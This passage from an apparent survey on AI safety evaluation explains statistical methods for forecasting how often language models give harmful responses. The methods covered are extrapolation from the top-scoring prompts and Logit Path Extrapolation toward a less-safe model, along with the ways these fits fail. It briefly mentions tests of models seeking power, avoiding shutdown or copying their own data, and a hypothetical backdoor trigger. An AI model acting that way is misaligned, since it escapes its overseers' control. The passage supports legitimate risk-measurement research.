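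Biroli's forecasts worked about equally well with each judge, and when counting only the responses that both judges flagged. This is good evidence that the shape of the curve does not depend on one judge, but each forecast still concerns what a particular judge will flag. The models were also small, and the main results come from a single set of English requests.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

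More attempts on the same requests are only one way that use exceeds testing. Users also send far more prompts than any test contains, and some of these will be worse than anything the tester tried. Jones and colleagues forecast how bad the worst prompt will be from the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test. Their method works as follows:

1. Measure the elicitation probability e(x) of each of m prompts.
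2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln e(x)), which rises as e(x) rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that reach it.
4. Extend the line to the much smaller share 1/n, where n is the expected number of prompts in use.

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in n reaches. A straight line in step 3 means that

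−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−B),

where C and B come from the fit. This resembles the best-of-N formula, but n counts different prompts instead of repeated attempts.

For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. With this tenfold increase in n, the exponent shrinks in magnitude by a third, from −6 to −4, and the formula shrinks it by another third for each further tenfold increase. The forecast is therefore 10⁻²·⁶⁷ (0.2%) for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 10⁻¹·⁷⁸ (1.7%) for the worst of 100,000.

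Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, gives some support for the straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum approaches one of three forms as the sample grows. The line is correct for one of these, the Gumbel distribution. Jones and colleagues argue for expecting this form by analogy with how language models improve during training, but they do not prove it.

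They tested the method on requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, with 100,000 prompts for each. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of one specific sentence, which they could calculate without sampling responses. They compared their forecasts with a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The table shows the average error as a factor, converted from a logarithmic scale.

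| Forecast for dangerous substances | Typical error, line through the top ten | Typical error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst prompt | 47-fold | 235-fold |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Chance of at least one failure, with one response per prompt | 19-fold | 330-fold |

The 47-fold average error covers tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts and forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. It is large partly because the probability that a model outputs an exact sentence can be extremely small, and a few very poor forecasts raise the average. Across these settings, 72% of the forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

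In a smaller experiment that was closer to real use, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 responses per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for a keyword anywhere in each response. The forecasts for the worst prompt were typically within a factor of 1.5. When no test prompt had an elicitation probability above 50% but a later prompt did, the method predicted this 75% of the time. However, 500 responses can't measure elicitation probabilities much below 1 in 500, so this experiment provides little evidence about rarer behaviour.

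The researchers also forecast misaligned actions using multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's own data elsewhere. They varied the system prompt, for example by telling the model to act as a medical or sales assistant. On a scale from 0 to 1, the forecast for the worst system prompt was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may be a poor guide to what it would do as an agent with real tools.

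The forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many prompts as the tests. Jones and colleagues expect that the method could extend to billions of prompts, reasoning that this lengthens the line on a logarithmic plot only slightly. But going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a millionfold increase, twice as far on that plot as their longest forecasts. They did not test forecasts that long, and their forecasts of the worst prompt became less accurate as the number of prompts grew.

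The fit can fail in several ways:

- **The top ten are unusual by chance.** In the invented example, suppose the prompt at 10⁻⁴ had instead been at 10⁻⁴·⁵, about three times lower. The forecast for 100,000 prompts would be almost six times lower.
- **The test is too small to reach the extreme tail.** The line describes only the highest scores in a large sample, and the top ten of 100 prompts may still be fairly ordinary.
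- **The tail has another shape.** In the experiment with sampled responses, many of the measured tails looked straight, but not all.
- **The prompts change.** Like a bound, the forecast applies only to prompts like those in the test, and attackers may adapt theirs to the model's responses.

### Measuring a less safe model

Logit Path Extrapolation, which Pernice and Aranguri introduced in 2026, keeps the prompt fixed and changes the model. Developers often have a version of the model with less safety training that often gives harmful responses. The method mixes this version with the original in different proportions, measures how often each mixture fails, and extrapolates the trend to estimate the original model's failure rate.

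Logits are the scores that a language model gives to each possible next token before converting them into probabilities. For each token, the mixture's logit is

α × (original model's logit) + (1 − α) × (less safe model's logit),

so α = 1 is the original model and α = 0 is the less safe one. In their experiments, the logarithm of the failure rate fell roughly in a straight line as α rose, once the rate was below 50%. If 30% of responses are harmful at α = 0.4 and 3% at α = 0.6, each step of 0.2 divides the rate by ten, and the forecast for the original model is 0.03%.

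A simple case shows why the line might be straight. Suppose the first token decides the outcome and has only two options, comply or refuse. The log odds of complying are the difference between the two logits, which is linear in α. When complying is rare, the odds and the probability are almost equal, so the log probability is nearly linear too. Real responses have many tokens and many ways to comply, so the result doesn't necessarily apply to them.

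Pernice and Aranguri used Qwen 3 4B and a copy with its internal refusal signal removed. They started with 200 HarmBench prompts and kept those for which the original model never complied in 100 runs. They split these prompts by whether the model complied at least once in 100,000 runs, then tested how well each method could tell the two groups apart.

Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt from the group that eventually failed gets a higher forecast than one from the other group. Logit Path Extrapolation matched the AUROC of plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer runs and did better than importance sampling.

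This test measures how well the method ranks prompts. If every forecast were 1,000 times too low, the ranking and the AUROC would be the same. The result supports using the method to decide which prompts to test further, but it does not show that a forecast of 10⁻⁵ is close to the true probability. The groups are also uncertain, because chance or a single mistake by the judge can put a prompt in the wrong group.

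The comparison with importance sampling is weaker than it looks, because Pernice and Aranguri drew their runs directly from the copy that doesn't refuse. Angell and colleagues adjusted their altered model to keep the importance weights more even, so a comparison with their version could be closer. But extrapolation needs only a pass or fail for each run, so it avoids uneven weights in long runs. Pernice and Aranguri suggest applying it to whole conversations but have not reported testing this.

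As with importance sampling, the estimate can be far too low if the model has a second way of failing. Suppose a model can comply in two ways. The probability of the first falls exponentially with α, from nearly 1 at α = 0 to 10⁻⁸ at α = 1. The probability of the second is 10⁻⁵ in every mixture. With 100 runs per mixture, the tester will almost certainly see only the first and forecast a rate of 10⁻⁸, about 1,000 times lower than the true rate.

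### Why a good fit is not a guarantee

Each of these forecasts, unlike PCT's detection guarantee or an upper confidence bound, relies on a fitted pattern continuing outside the measured range, which it may not do.

In the Beta example, about 91% of prompts have failed after 100 attempts. If the tester stops there, the remaining prompts could have θ = 0 or θ = 0.001, since either would usually produce no failures in 100 attempts. After 10,000 attempts, about 91% of prompts would have failed in the first case and almost 100% in the second. A fitted Beta distribution predicts 99%, but that prediction depends on the choice of distribution as well as the data.

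Two curves can fit the measured range equally well but diverge beyond it. On Qwen 2.5 3B, Biroli's method and Feng and colleagues' method were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, so a tester who stopped there would have had no evidence for choosing between them.

The same problem affects forecasts across prompts. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 contains a backdoor trigger that always makes the model fail. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 1% chance of including one, so the ten highest elicitation probabilities will almost always come from ordinary prompts. The line fitted to those ten points then won't account for the trigger, even if it fits them well. Among 100,000 prompts in use, there is a 63% chance of at least one trigger.

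A tester can check a forecasting method by fitting it to a small part of the data and predicting the rest. Most of the evidence in this section comes from such checks, which measure the method's error over a particular range. If a method predicted results at 1,000 attempts well from 100, a tester has some reason to trust it for a similar forecast on similar prompts, but its accuracy at a million attempts is still untested.
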